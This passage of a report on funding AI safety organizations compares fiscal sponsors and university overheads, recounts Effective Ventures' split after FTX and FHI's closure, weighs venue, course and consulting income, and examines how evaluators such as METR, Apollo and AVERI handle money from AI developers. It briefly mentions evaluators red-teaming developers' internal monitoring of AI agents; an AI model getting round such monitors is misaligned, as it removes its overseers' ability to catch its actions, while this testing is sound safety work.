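| University at 10% | 10% of direct costs | about $455,000 |
| University at 25% | 25% of direct costs | $400,000 |
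| University at 50% | 50% of direct costs | about $333,000 |

A university that charges 10% costs about as much as a sponsor. At 50%, the group has at least $117,000 less to spend than with Ashgro, enough to pay another researcher. But the university usually provides an office, while a sponsored team has to rent one. Five desks at $800 a month each would cost $48,000 a year and leave an Ashgro project with $402,000–427,000, only slightly more than it would have at a university charging 25%.

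A flat percentage also becomes harder to justify as a project grows. A 7% fee on $5M is $350,000 a year, which would pay for the project to have two or three operations staff of its own. Under Rethink Charity's rates, which fall as a project grows, the fee would be $122,000.

### Leaving a sponsor

Lightcone Infrastructure used to be legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. When Oliver Habryka asked for money on Manifund, he was setting up a new charity to replace this arrangement. He expected many of Lightcone's staff to move with him, while others would stay at CFAR and work for the new charity under contract, at least at first. Under Model A, even a team with its own leader, budget and reputation has to move its staff to a new employer before it can be independent.

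The separation can take much longer when the sponsor is in trouble. Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in Britain and the US, was sponsoring around a dozen projects when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of its major funders, collapsed in November 2022. The projects included the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). They shared EV's legal status, so they also shared its legal risks, whether or not they had taken money from FTX.

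According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the two charities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8M, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They used money that had come from FTX or that another donor had agreed to put towards the settlement, so donations to particular projects did not go to FTX's creditors.

The projects were still affected in other ways, as Robinson (2024), who headed the US charity at the time, describes in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*. For several months, staff needed central approval to comment publicly on FTX. Even projects with little interest in commenting would have shared the cost if another project's remarks had led to a lawsuit. An outside investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, and executives had less time for everything else.

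EV was also badly prepared. It had a combined budget of over $100M, but in mid-2022 its only in-house lawyer had just started and covered all the projects operating in Britain. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect using EV's unrestricted funds, which nobody had allocated to them. This is a particular danger of Model A, because one project's overspending can use up money that protects the others.

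Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, opened an inquiry into EV's British charity, which had received over £3M from FTX's foundation (Charity Commission, 2024). Robinson reports that the regulator found no major problems in practice. EV still decided to make all its projects independent, partly so that one project's legal or financial trouble would no longer threaten the others.

EV announced this in December 2023 and expected it to take one or two years. 80,000 Hours (2025) finished leaving about 17 months later, with one new British organization to run its services and another to handle donations. CEA's progress report for 2025, *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), describes CEA as still part of EV. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* reports that EV's British charity now expects to wind down "in 2026 or beyond". A project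 funded by a one-year grant could run out of money before it completed a move like this.

Robinson still thinks fiscal sponsors can be useful if they do the job properly, and that small projects will find it hard to run their own operations. Other sponsors, such as Ashgro and the sponsor introduced in *Announcing SparkWell*, now offer some of what EV did. A project choosing between them should ask what the sponsor's other projects do, how it keeps each project's money separate, and what happens to unspent grants when a project leaves.

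Some charities aren't ready to be sponsors. According to its notes, Manifold considered sponsoring the Long-Term Future Fund but worried about its loose accounting, with all its money in "one big pot". Its staff were comfortable taking some legal risks with their own young nonprofit, but they thought a sponsor should meet a higher standard because projects pay it to handle the legal work.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

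A research group at a university is much like a Model A project, because the university employs the group's staff and receives its grants. But a university can also offer degrees, academic standing and better access to public research money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, benefited from all three before the university closed it.

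*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a longtime researcher's account of the institute (FHI) at Oxford. FHI won a €2M grant from the European Research Council for work on decisions under uncertainty, and it funded doctoral students from nearly every division of the university, including law, computer science and medicine. An independent nonprofit could have paid for their research but not awarded their degrees. FHI's researchers also spoke to the UK parliament and advised the United Nations, and the Oxford name probably made people more willing to listen to them.

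From 2005 to 2016, FHI got about 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. That is as concentrated as funding split equally among 2.3 to 2.5 donors, depending on how the private gifts were divided. Money was tight in the early years, and researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to cover costs. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6M in 2017 and £13.3M in 2018. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff.

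FHI couldn't spend much of the larger grant. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Even before the freeze, FHI had found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose main discipline was not philosophy. Its administrators once had to deal with 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

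FHI's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers left during the freeze, and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Sandberg admits his account is not impartial, and the faculty might explain its decisions differently. He also blames FHI for neglecting university politics, misjudging how its messages would come across, and keeping an informal structure too long as it grew. A group with better university relations might have negotiated an end to the freeze.

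More donors would not have saved FHI, because the faculty had stopped it from raising money and it already had a large grant it couldn't spend. A funder worried about this could ask the university to agree in advance that unspent money will move with the researchers if they leave. The group could also keep part of its funding outside the university.

### Charities that buy things for university groups

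An outside charity, such as the US-based Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), can hire assistants, buy equipment or pay for travel on behalf of a university group. The group keeps its academic posts and students, and the donor avoids sending every purchase through the university.

If a donor gives a group $500,000 through a university that charges 50% on direct costs, the group can spend about $333,000. If $200,000 of the gift goes instead through an outside charity that charges 7% of spending, the group can spend about $187,000 through the charity and $200,000 through the university, or $387,000 in total. The saving would be small if the university charged only 10%, but the outside charity might still be worth using because it can hire and buy more quickly.

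The group would still depend on its university for offices, academic posts and permission to supervise students. During FHI's freeze, an outside charity could have used new money to employ a researcher, but it could not have given that person a post at Oxford or spent the grant Oxford already held.

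## Can courses, venues and consulting pay for safety work?

A nonprofit can also earn money by selling places on a course, renting out rooms or doing research for clients. Customers don't need to care about AI safety, so they can bring new money into the field. But serving them costs money, and only the surplus can replace donations. Organizations that have published figures show a small surplus or a loss.

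### Lighthaven's accounts

Lighthaven, Lightcone Infrastructure's campus in Berkeley, hosts conferences, residencies and training programs. Lightcone bought the site, then a hotel, for $16.5M and spent at least $6M more renovating it.

| Lighthaven in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income from clients | $3.2M |
| Running costs | −$2.6M |
| Surplus before interest | $0.6M |
| Mortgage interest | −$1.0M |
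| Shortfall | −$0.4M |

Clients covered the running costs and more than half of the interest, and donors paid the rest. Lightcone has applied for an exemption from about $300,000 a year in property tax. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will also get a refund, which would reduce the 2025 shortfall to about $100,000.

Leaving aside an interest payment postponed from 2024, Lightcone's work cost $5.3M that year. Clients paid 60% of that, and donations had to cover the other $2.1M. The 60% is a misleading measure of independence from donors, because without Lighthaven, Lightcone would have needed only about $1.7M in donations, for LessWrong and its other projects.

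Part of the shortfall arises because Lightcone Infrastructure chooses to charge some Lighthaven clients less than it could. When the venue opened, Lightcone usually charged $100–250 per person per day for a conference or retreat, but it gave large discounts to groups whose work it considered good for the world. In 2024, it priced many events halfway between the extra cost of hosting them and the most the client would pay. If hosting costs $40,000 and the client would pay up to $80,000, the price is $60,000. If that client claims its limit is $60,000, it pays only $50,000, so the method relies on clients to state their limits honestly.

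On average, organizers valued their events at about twice the extra cost of hosting, as in this example. If that was true throughout 2025, the events were worth about $1M more to clients than they paid, which is over twice the shortfall. One commenter had urged Lightcone to charge regular customers almost as much as they were willing to pay. This might close the shortfall, but some of those customers are nonprofits that share Lightcone's donors, who would end up paying the higher prices.

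### What a bad year would cost donors

Suppose Lighthaven's income fell by 20%, or $640,000. If its costs stayed the same, donors would have to cover $1.04M instead of $400,000. If its costs fell by two-thirds of the lost income, as the pricing example implies, they would have to cover about $610,000. Lightcone would owe $1M in interest either way, so its donors in effect bear the risk that the venue's income falls.

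Lighthaven also depended heavily on one client, MATS, which paid about $1.2M in 2025, more than a third of the venue's income, and booked it for five months. MATS then planned to move its summer program to its own space. Lightcone still expected to earn $100,000–200,000 more in 2026 than in 2025, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client.

The forecast is plausible. MATS paid Lightcone about $240,000 a month for five months, and other clients paid about $286,000 a month over the remaining seven, assuming none of their bookings overlapped with MATS. At the higher rate, Lightcone would take in $3.4M over a full year, but it would have to fill MATS's five months with many short events instead of one long booking.

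Jaan Tallinn, one of Lightcone's main donors through SFF, also provided the mortgage on its campus. If he stopped giving, Lightcone would still owe him about $1M a year in interest. Selling the campus would end those payments but might leave little for other work, because the mortgage is about $20M and a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay less than that.

### Which courses charge?

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that students take online in small groups. The Center for Applied Rationality's workshops teach reasoning skills rather than AI safety and cost $1,900–4,900 for four and a half days, including meals, accommodation and four coaching calls afterwards. People who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 a year pay the lowest price, and those who earn over $175,000 generally pay the highest.

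CFAR used a similar scale of prices and wanted the fees to cover the extra cost of each workshop and a little of the cost of running the organization. The fees don't support everything it does, and CFAR has also asked for donations. It runs few workshops. CFAR (2026) announced one for the fall after holding two in late 2025 and early 2026, so even a good surplus on each would bring in little money in a year.

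Lightcone's own paid events have had mixed results. Its conference for bloggers, LessOnline, barely broke even in 2024 but made $50,000–100,000 in 2025, when over 600 people came. Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency, brought in $2,000–4,000 from each of its 41 participants and about $75,000 from sponsors. Lightcone estimates that Inkhaven still cost it about $50,000, mainly because it could have rented the campus to somebody else that month.

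### The arithmetic of a fee

Suppose a workshop has n places and charges a fee f, but gives away a share s of the places. Each place costs v, and the workshop has fixed costs F, such as teachers' pay. The surplus is

n[(1 − s)f − v] − F

The table assumes 40 places, a $4,000 fee, a cost of $1,800 per place and $50,000 in fixed costs.

| Free places | Fee income | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
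| 0 | $160,000 | $122,000 | $38,000 |
| 10 | $120,000 | $122,000 | −$2,000 |
| 20 | $80,000 | $122,000 | −$42,000 |

Giving away a quarter of the places wipes out the surplus. A free place costs the organizer $4,000 if somebody would have paid for it, but only $1,800 if it would otherwise have been empty and cost nothing. Adding places helps only if fewer than 55% of them are free. Above that share, the fees don't cover the cost of the places, so a bigger workshop loses more money.

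A sliding scale has a similar effect. If a third of the participants paid CFAR's highest price and the rest paid its lowest, the average fee would be $2,900. With the costs assumed above, the workshop would lose $6,000 even without any free places.

An online course is much cheaper to run. If a facilitator earned $50 an hour and spent 30 hours with a group of eight, facilitation would cost about $190 per student. BlueDot could probably charge more than that. A $500 fee, for example, would leave about $310 per student for the curriculum and other staff.

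BlueDot Impact has little financial need to charge its students. According to its *Technical AI Safety Project*, it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and raised $71M. Charging 10,000 students $500 each would have brought in $5M, or 7% of that amount, even if the fee had deterred no one.

The students a course fee deters could matter more than the money it raises. Suppose 100 people would take a free course, but only 80 would pay $500. The fee raises $40,000 and loses 20 students. If one student in 50 becomes a safety researcher, the fee loses 0.4 researchers, or one for every $100,000 raised. A donor who would pay more than $100,000 for another researcher should prefer the free course, provided that the deterred students are as promising as those who would pay.

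### When an employer or a government pays

Employers can often pay more than students. In the workshop above, 15 employer-funded places at $8,000 would bring in the same amount as 30 places at $4,000. The organizer could then give away 25 places instead of 10 and still come within $2,000 of breaking even.

BlueDot Impact typically doesn't run its courses for companies or institutions, though it may make an exception for a particularly valuable opportunity. A paying employer would probably want to choose the participants, and it might prefer lessons on complying with current rules to lessons on unsolved research problems. If the organizer taught everyone the same material, students with free places would get a course designed for the employer's staff.

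Governments are also possible customers, and the European Commission already pays for workshops on AI risks. Training officials may be more useful than training a company's staff, because officials can apply what they learn when they write or enforce rules. But one contract to train officials may not lead to another, so hiring permanent teachers for it is risky.

### Consulting for companies outside AI development

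Consulting takes up researchers' time, but it doesn't require a mortgage. Epoch AI lists several clients that don't build frontier models. It has advised AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and studied trends in reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment fund. It also wrote a report with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) on the energy demand of AI training.

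Epoch keeps editorial control over what it publishes and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. These rules offer less protection when the client wants the work kept private. Investors have good reason to want this, because a forecast is less valuable to a trader once everybody has read it.

Even at industry consultants' prices, this work is unlikely to replace Epoch's main donor. At a 20% margin, Epoch would need more than $110M in contracts to replace Coefficient's $22.7M grant from October 2026. It would need about $2.3M in contracts to replace the $451,000 it got from SFF that month, which is more realistic but still a lot of work.

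If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and spends a quarter of her time on contracts, that time costs the nonprofit $50,000. At a 20% margin, clients pay $62,500 and the nonprofit has $12,500 left over. Sixteen researchers would have to do this to pay for one more. Contracts make more sense if they are also useful research. Epoch worked with EPRI partly because EPRI's expertise would make Epoch's work on energy more accurate.

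Some clients pay less than the work costs. Lightcone received about $100,000 for its work on *AI 2027*, less than it spent on salaries for the project. The payment was low because the scenario's team was also short of money. Lightcone was happy to support the project, but jobs like this also need donations.

Selling ads would take less staff time but wouldn't raise much. Lightcone once estimated that ads on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1M.

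### Which income is taxable?

A US charity pays tax on its profits from a business that it carries on regularly and that isn't substantially related to its mission. Spending the profits on the mission doesn't make the business related. The federal rate is 21%, and the first $1,000 of profit is exempt. Whether a sale is related depends on the details, but these examples give a rough guide.

| Source | Probably related | Probably unrelated |
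|---|---|---|
| Venue | AI safety conference | Wedding |
| Course | Training in safety research | General office skills |
| Consulting | Research published for everyone | Private advice to an investor |

Whether the student or an employer pays for a training course makes little difference to how the fee is taxed. The customer can matter for research, because the tax code exempts income from research for the US government even if the subject is unrelated to the charity's mission. Income from a single unrelated job may also be untaxed because the charity doesn't do such work regularly.

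Lightcone looks for venue customers outside its own community, and Tagvenue's *Lighthaven* lists one of the houses on campus as having a wedding license. Rent from property is usually exempt from tax, even when the tenant's event is unrelated to the nonprofit's mission. But a landlord can lose the exemption by providing substantial services, as a hotel does, and part of the rent may be taxable if the landlord bought the property with a loan.

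Federal tax is a poor reason to turn down a profitable booking. A venue would pay about $3,000 on a wedding that made a taxable profit of $15,000. Weddings could cost Lightcone more in local property tax. California generally exempts only property that charities use for charitable purposes, so frequent weddings could put some of the $300,000 a year at risk.

A charity that did mostly unrelated business could lose its federal tax exemption. A charity relying on the fees test would also have to keep its unrelated business income under that test's limit, which is much lower. Some charities put a large unrelated business into a separate taxable company, which protects the charity's status but adds accounts and a board to manage.

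### Drift towards customers who can pay

MATS trained AI safety researchers at Lighthaven for five months of the year, which is close to what Lightcone intended the campus for. But Lightcone expects the venue to earn more in the long run without MATS. A manager who considered only income would be glad to see MATS leave, and would not have run Inkhaven in a month when the campus could host paying conferences.

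Lightcone gives discounts to resist the pressure to favor richer clients. It can afford these discounts only because donors cover the shortfall. Without their support, it would have to raise prices, find richer clients or sell its venue. Earned income therefore gives a nonprofit less freedom than the same amount of unrestricted donations, because the nonprofit has to keep offering what customers want.

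Customers can still constrain a nonprofit less than a large donor does. A company that rents Lighthaven for a weekend has no say in what LessWrong publishes, and Lightcone can replace that customer without changing its own strategy. Payment is also evidence that somebody values the service, which is hard to get from people who attend for free.

Paid work can also put off donors. Lightcone charged the market rate to build the website for the report on reforming the Democratic Party, and it stayed out of the content, partly because a charity can't support candidates for office. The project was one reason a $100,000 donor stopped giving, so Lightcone would have to subtract part of that lost gift from whatever it earned on the job.

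## What do AI developers pay evaluators for, and who refuses the money?

AI developers are the obvious customers for a nonprofit that tests AI models, because they have plenty of money and need its skills, but they are also the companies it has to judge. Third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, handle this conflict of interest differently. METR refuses developers' cash, Epoch AI accepts it for some projects, and Apollo Research generally charges for its work.

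### What developers get

Developers use outside tests to supplement their own. Internal teams at Frontier Model Forum's member companies typically assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, according to the Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Outside evaluators can confirm the results, apply independent methods or add expertise. The companies use them "where appropriate", so a company with a capable internal team may buy very little outside testing.

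These are some of the services that METR and Epoch have provided.

| Service | Example | Who paid for the evaluator's time? |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | METR on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Donors |
| Review of a company's risk report | METR on Anthropic's reports (2025–26) | Donors |
| Red-teaming | METR on Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents (2026) | Donors |
| Benchmark | Epoch's FrontierMath, for OpenAI (2024/25) | OpenAI |
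| Data audit | Epoch on FrontierMath's data, for OpenAI (2026) | Probably OpenAI |

Epoch AI lists eight projects with developers: three with OpenAI, three with Google DeepMind, one with xAI and one with Anthropic. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, later caused a dispute over how Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's role. The benchmark also led to more work in 2026, when Epoch audited its data for OpenAI, worked with OpenAI on a way to check solutions to unsolved problems, and tested a Google DeepMind mathematics system on it.

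METR does similar work but accepts no compensation for it. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of AI companies and their models since 2023. The companies took part in 19 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### Free access is also worth money

Developers give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they normally bill for model use. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This creates a conflict of interest, which METR's head, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in a fundraising comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that several companies gave it free access even when it wasn't evaluating their models.

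A donor can replace some of this support. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, which suggests how much an active research group might need. With a similar grant, METR could buy tokens for public models at the normal price without owing the developer anything.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's cooperation for much of its work, because that work requires access to unreleased models or to confidential records of how the company uses them. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first tests as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments from developers.

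Evaluators have gained much deeper access since then. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including overheads, three weeks of work costs about $29,000. Donors can easily afford that, but not every evaluator could do the job or persuade a company to allow it.

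Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Apollo is working towards formal security certification. Client fees can cover part of the cost of security, but METR has to pay for it from donations.

### METR's rule on gifts

METR used to accept donations from developers' employees. According to Barnes's comment, it excluded senior decision-makers and wanted less than half of its funding to come from employees. If everyone else gave $17M, for example, employees could have given almost as much.

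METR now refuses any gift made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction. The rule was in place by the current version of METR's *Why donate?*, which dates from some time after May 2026. METR tells donors that relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy", and that independent funding helps it make its research as accurate as possible.

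This is a general reason for independence, but it fits the stricter rule. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, so they could lose money if METR published a damaging report. Their gifts would also make METR look biased when it compared companies. If OpenAI employees provided 40% of METR's income and METR found that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than OpenAI's, Anthropic could easily dismiss the finding, even if it was correct.

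Barnes's old rule let AI developers' employees provide almost half of METR's budget. That limit would probably have become harder to defend as employees got richer, and the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could let many of them give far more. METR gave up access to this money shortly before it was likely to grow.

The rule still allows some indirect gifts. If an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift. An employee can't get around the rule with a donor-advised fund, because the employee would still direct the grant. The wording that METR gives donors also doesn't mention former employees or outside investors in AI companies.

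### The donors METR found instead

METR's first large institutional grant came through The Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38M for Canary, a joint project with the research organization RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17M, more than nine times what MIRI's 350 donors gave in its 2025 campaign.

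METR now names 16 sources of donations, not counting individuals from the trading firm Jane Street:

| Type | Named supporters |
|---|---|
| Funding initiative | The Audacious Project |
| Foundations and similar donors | Sijbrandij Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Packard Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, Astralis Foundation, Expa.org |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute |
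| Pooled funds and grant rounds | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Individuals | David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman |

Coefficient Giving isn't on METR's list of donors, although METR also thanks many supporters it doesn't name. Pew and Packard are large general foundations that give mostly to other causes, so METR has brought some new money into AI safety. The list doesn't include amounts, so the concentration of METR's income can't be calculated, but METR could probably lose any one of the smaller donors without changing its plans.

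Other evaluators would find it hard to copy this, because few nonprofits can show a general foundation a record comparable to METR's. METR had already worked with several leading developers, and its measurements of how long a task AI can complete have become central to forecasts of AI progress.

### Apollo's and Epoch's conditions

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as they do in established industries. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks clients for fair market value, at least until the field develops better ways to pay evaluators. Apollo ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025, according to its *About Apollo*.

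Apollo doesn't accept payment that depends on a test's result. A developer can pay it $500,000 for a test, for example, but can't offer another $500,000 if the model passes. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this rule, a company could pay a modest price for the test and add a much larger gift.

The published rules set no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer. If a single company provided half of it through ordinary contracts, Apollo would be following the rules but would lose half its income if that client left. A cap would reduce this risk but could force Apollo to turn down useful work.

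Apollo doesn't let staff work on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. This lets it hire people who used to work for a developer and still own shares, but it can leave a small team short of experts. If two of six evaluators owned shares in the client, for example, only four could work on the evaluation.

Epoch applies its usual rule on editorial control to developers too, but the rule covers only what it publishes, so a developer could still commission private work. Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It expects these investments to leave it with more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. But if AI shares fall, its reserves could shrink at the same time as its donors' wealth.

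METR is independent of company money but still can't publish everything it sees. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information, not approval, and made minor edits after their comments. However, some details that supported its main claims had already been removed, and METR didn't always note these cuts in the text. It also offered companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to leave the project without publicity, because it needs good relations with them.

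A newer group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), does accept money from AI company employees. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a nonprofit think tank that works out how to make outside audits effective and universal. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5M, partly from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. It takes credits for using models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

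The table compares the four policies. A dash means that the group's main public statements on funding don't cover the point.

| | METR | Epoch AI | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | Refuses | Accepts contracts | Charges market prices, refuses other grants and investments | Refuses |
| Access | Accepts free models and tokens | Discloses data access agreements | Has tested models before release | Accepts free credits |
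| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses | — | — | Accepts |
| Staff who own shares in a developer | Reduces conflicts where possible, discloses the rest | — | Sit out evaluations of that company | — |
| Publication | Companies see drafts but don't approve them | Keeps editorial control | Decides project by project, private by default | — |

Apollo's default is meant to stop dangerous research from spreading, and Apollo redacts sensitive information from what it publishes. The difference between METR and AVERI also makes sense. METR tests particular companies' models, so a gift from one company's staff creates a direct conflict of interest. AVERI mainly designs and promotes a system of audits, and employees who give to it are funding more scrutiny of their own employers. If AVERI started to audit companies itself, it would have good reason to adopt METR's rule.

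### The case for charging

Fee income grows with demand for evaluations. Suppose an evaluation costs $500,000 and the evaluator charges $600,000. Ten evaluations a year leave $1M for research that no client would buy, and twenty leave $2M. An evaluator that works for free needs $5M in donations for ten evaluations and $10M for twenty. If its donors don't give more, it has to turn developers away just as more of them want outside tests.

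It is also reasonable to make very rich companies pay to test the risks they create. When donors pay for an evaluation, they save the developer money, and they could have funded work that no customer would pay for, such as a critical study. METR's supporters are in effect paying extra for findings that readers have less reason to doubt.

The extra cost is largest in hiring. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree because pay at those companies has risen so fast. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, according to its *Careers* page. Many AI companies also give staff shares, which a nonprofit can't do.

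At $500,000 per researcher per year, the $17M from The Audacious Project pays for 34 researcher-years of work. If competition pushed the cost to $700,000, the grant would pay for only 24. Apollo could try to pass the increase on to its clients, since they caused it, but METR would have to ask its donors for more money or do less work.

Fees are less useful for spreading risk because there are few companies to charge. METR names only five developers that have taken part in its pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each would lose 20% of its fees if one left, and would struggle to replace it. The five also compete in the same market, so a downturn could make several of them cut their testing budgets at once.

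A nonprofit could charge developers but raise enough in donations to survive without their fees. If it had $10M in donations and $2M in developer contracts, losing every contract would cut its income by a sixth. But even with only $2M in contracts, it could no longer say that it takes no money from the companies it tests. Keeping contracts small therefore does little to protect that reputation, and an evaluator that already works for developers doesn't give it up by adding clients.

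Becoming a company, as Apollo did in 2026, makes sense for an evaluator that expects fees to pay for most of its growth. Investors would have little reason to buy shares in an organization that, like METR, refuses its richest potential customers.

### Who would pay for audits?

Most outside testing is still voluntary, but Illinois has passed an audit law whose duties begin in 2028. Evaluators that hire early to meet the demand it creates will need other money to pay salaries until then.

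If developers have to pay the auditors themselves, as companies normally do for financial audits, Apollo can accept the new income but METR can't under its present policy. A government could instead charge developers a fee and use it to pay the auditors. METR might be able to accept that, because it already works for the European AI Office.

Voluntary audits could become more common in the meantime. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage says AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. The Decoder reports that customers and insurers could push developers towards audits even if governments don't require them. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10M a year and offers a 20% discount after an independent audit. The developer would then save money by buying any audit that cost less than $2M.

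In this example, the developer pays the auditor and also chooses it, unless the insurer has its own list of auditors. If the insurer hired the auditor directly, the payment would come from a company that loses money when the auditor misses a problem. METR's objection to money from AI companies wouldn't apply in the same way.

AVERI's proposals would also make audits a steadier source of work. They include four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. A short audit brings in a single fee, while continuous verification would need permanent staff. But the market might stay small. If six developers each paid $2M a year, evaluators and commercial auditing firms would be competing for a total of $12M.

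Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but for an outside organization, could also bring in regular income. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to using them in September 2026. Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. At $500,000 per person per year, placing two evaluators at each of four developers would cost $4M a year, while a three-week visit by one person would cost $29,000.

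Donors might pay $4M to keep the evaluators independent. If the developer paid instead, the evaluators would depend on it for their salaries as well as their office space and system access. A multi-year contract, paid in advance, that the developer couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding would give them some protection. Without these terms, they could lose a large part of their staff budget at short notice.

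Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. If four companies each paid $5M, the fund could spend $20M on evaluators. Because the fund would hire the evaluators, a company that disliked a report couldn't simply cancel the evaluator's contract.

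A pooled fund makes the evaluator less dependent on any one company, but all the money still comes from the industry, so METR would probably have to decline it unless METR changed its policy. The fund's managers would also need the power to choose evaluators that its members disliked, and the members would have to keep paying afterwards. The Forum's earlier AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down, so an evaluator would want a commitment of several years before hiring staff with money from a new one.

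## Does payment by the company under test change the findings?

Payment probably does change the findings, judging by fields with better evidence than AI. Pollution auditors in India reported lower emissions, and a US credit rating agency gave higher ratings, when the companies they reviewed chose and paid them. Industry-funded drug studies also favor the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The effect of the money alone is harder to judge, because a company that pays a reviewer usually also chooses it and controls what it can see.

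### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its emissions on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with 473 factories. They left half of the factories under the old rules and changed four things for the rest:

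- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent technicians repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Near the end of the trial, technicians also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules. Auditors' readings at those factories falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit 29% of the time. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

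The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), shows this for soot and dust from boilers. Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the technicians'. An AI evaluator under similar pressure might report a dangerous capability but place it just below the level at which the developer must add safeguards.

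Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure it. Price was part of the problem. A thorough audit cost 20,000–40,000 rupees, and factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average. Several reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit. The trial paid 45,000 rupees for an audit in its first year.

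The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid and whether anyone checked the work, so it doesn't measure the effect of payment alone. There is some evidence on the separate changes. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers didn't randomize that change. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment alone would work, because factories could still shop for a lenient auditor.

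### Bond ratings and drug studies

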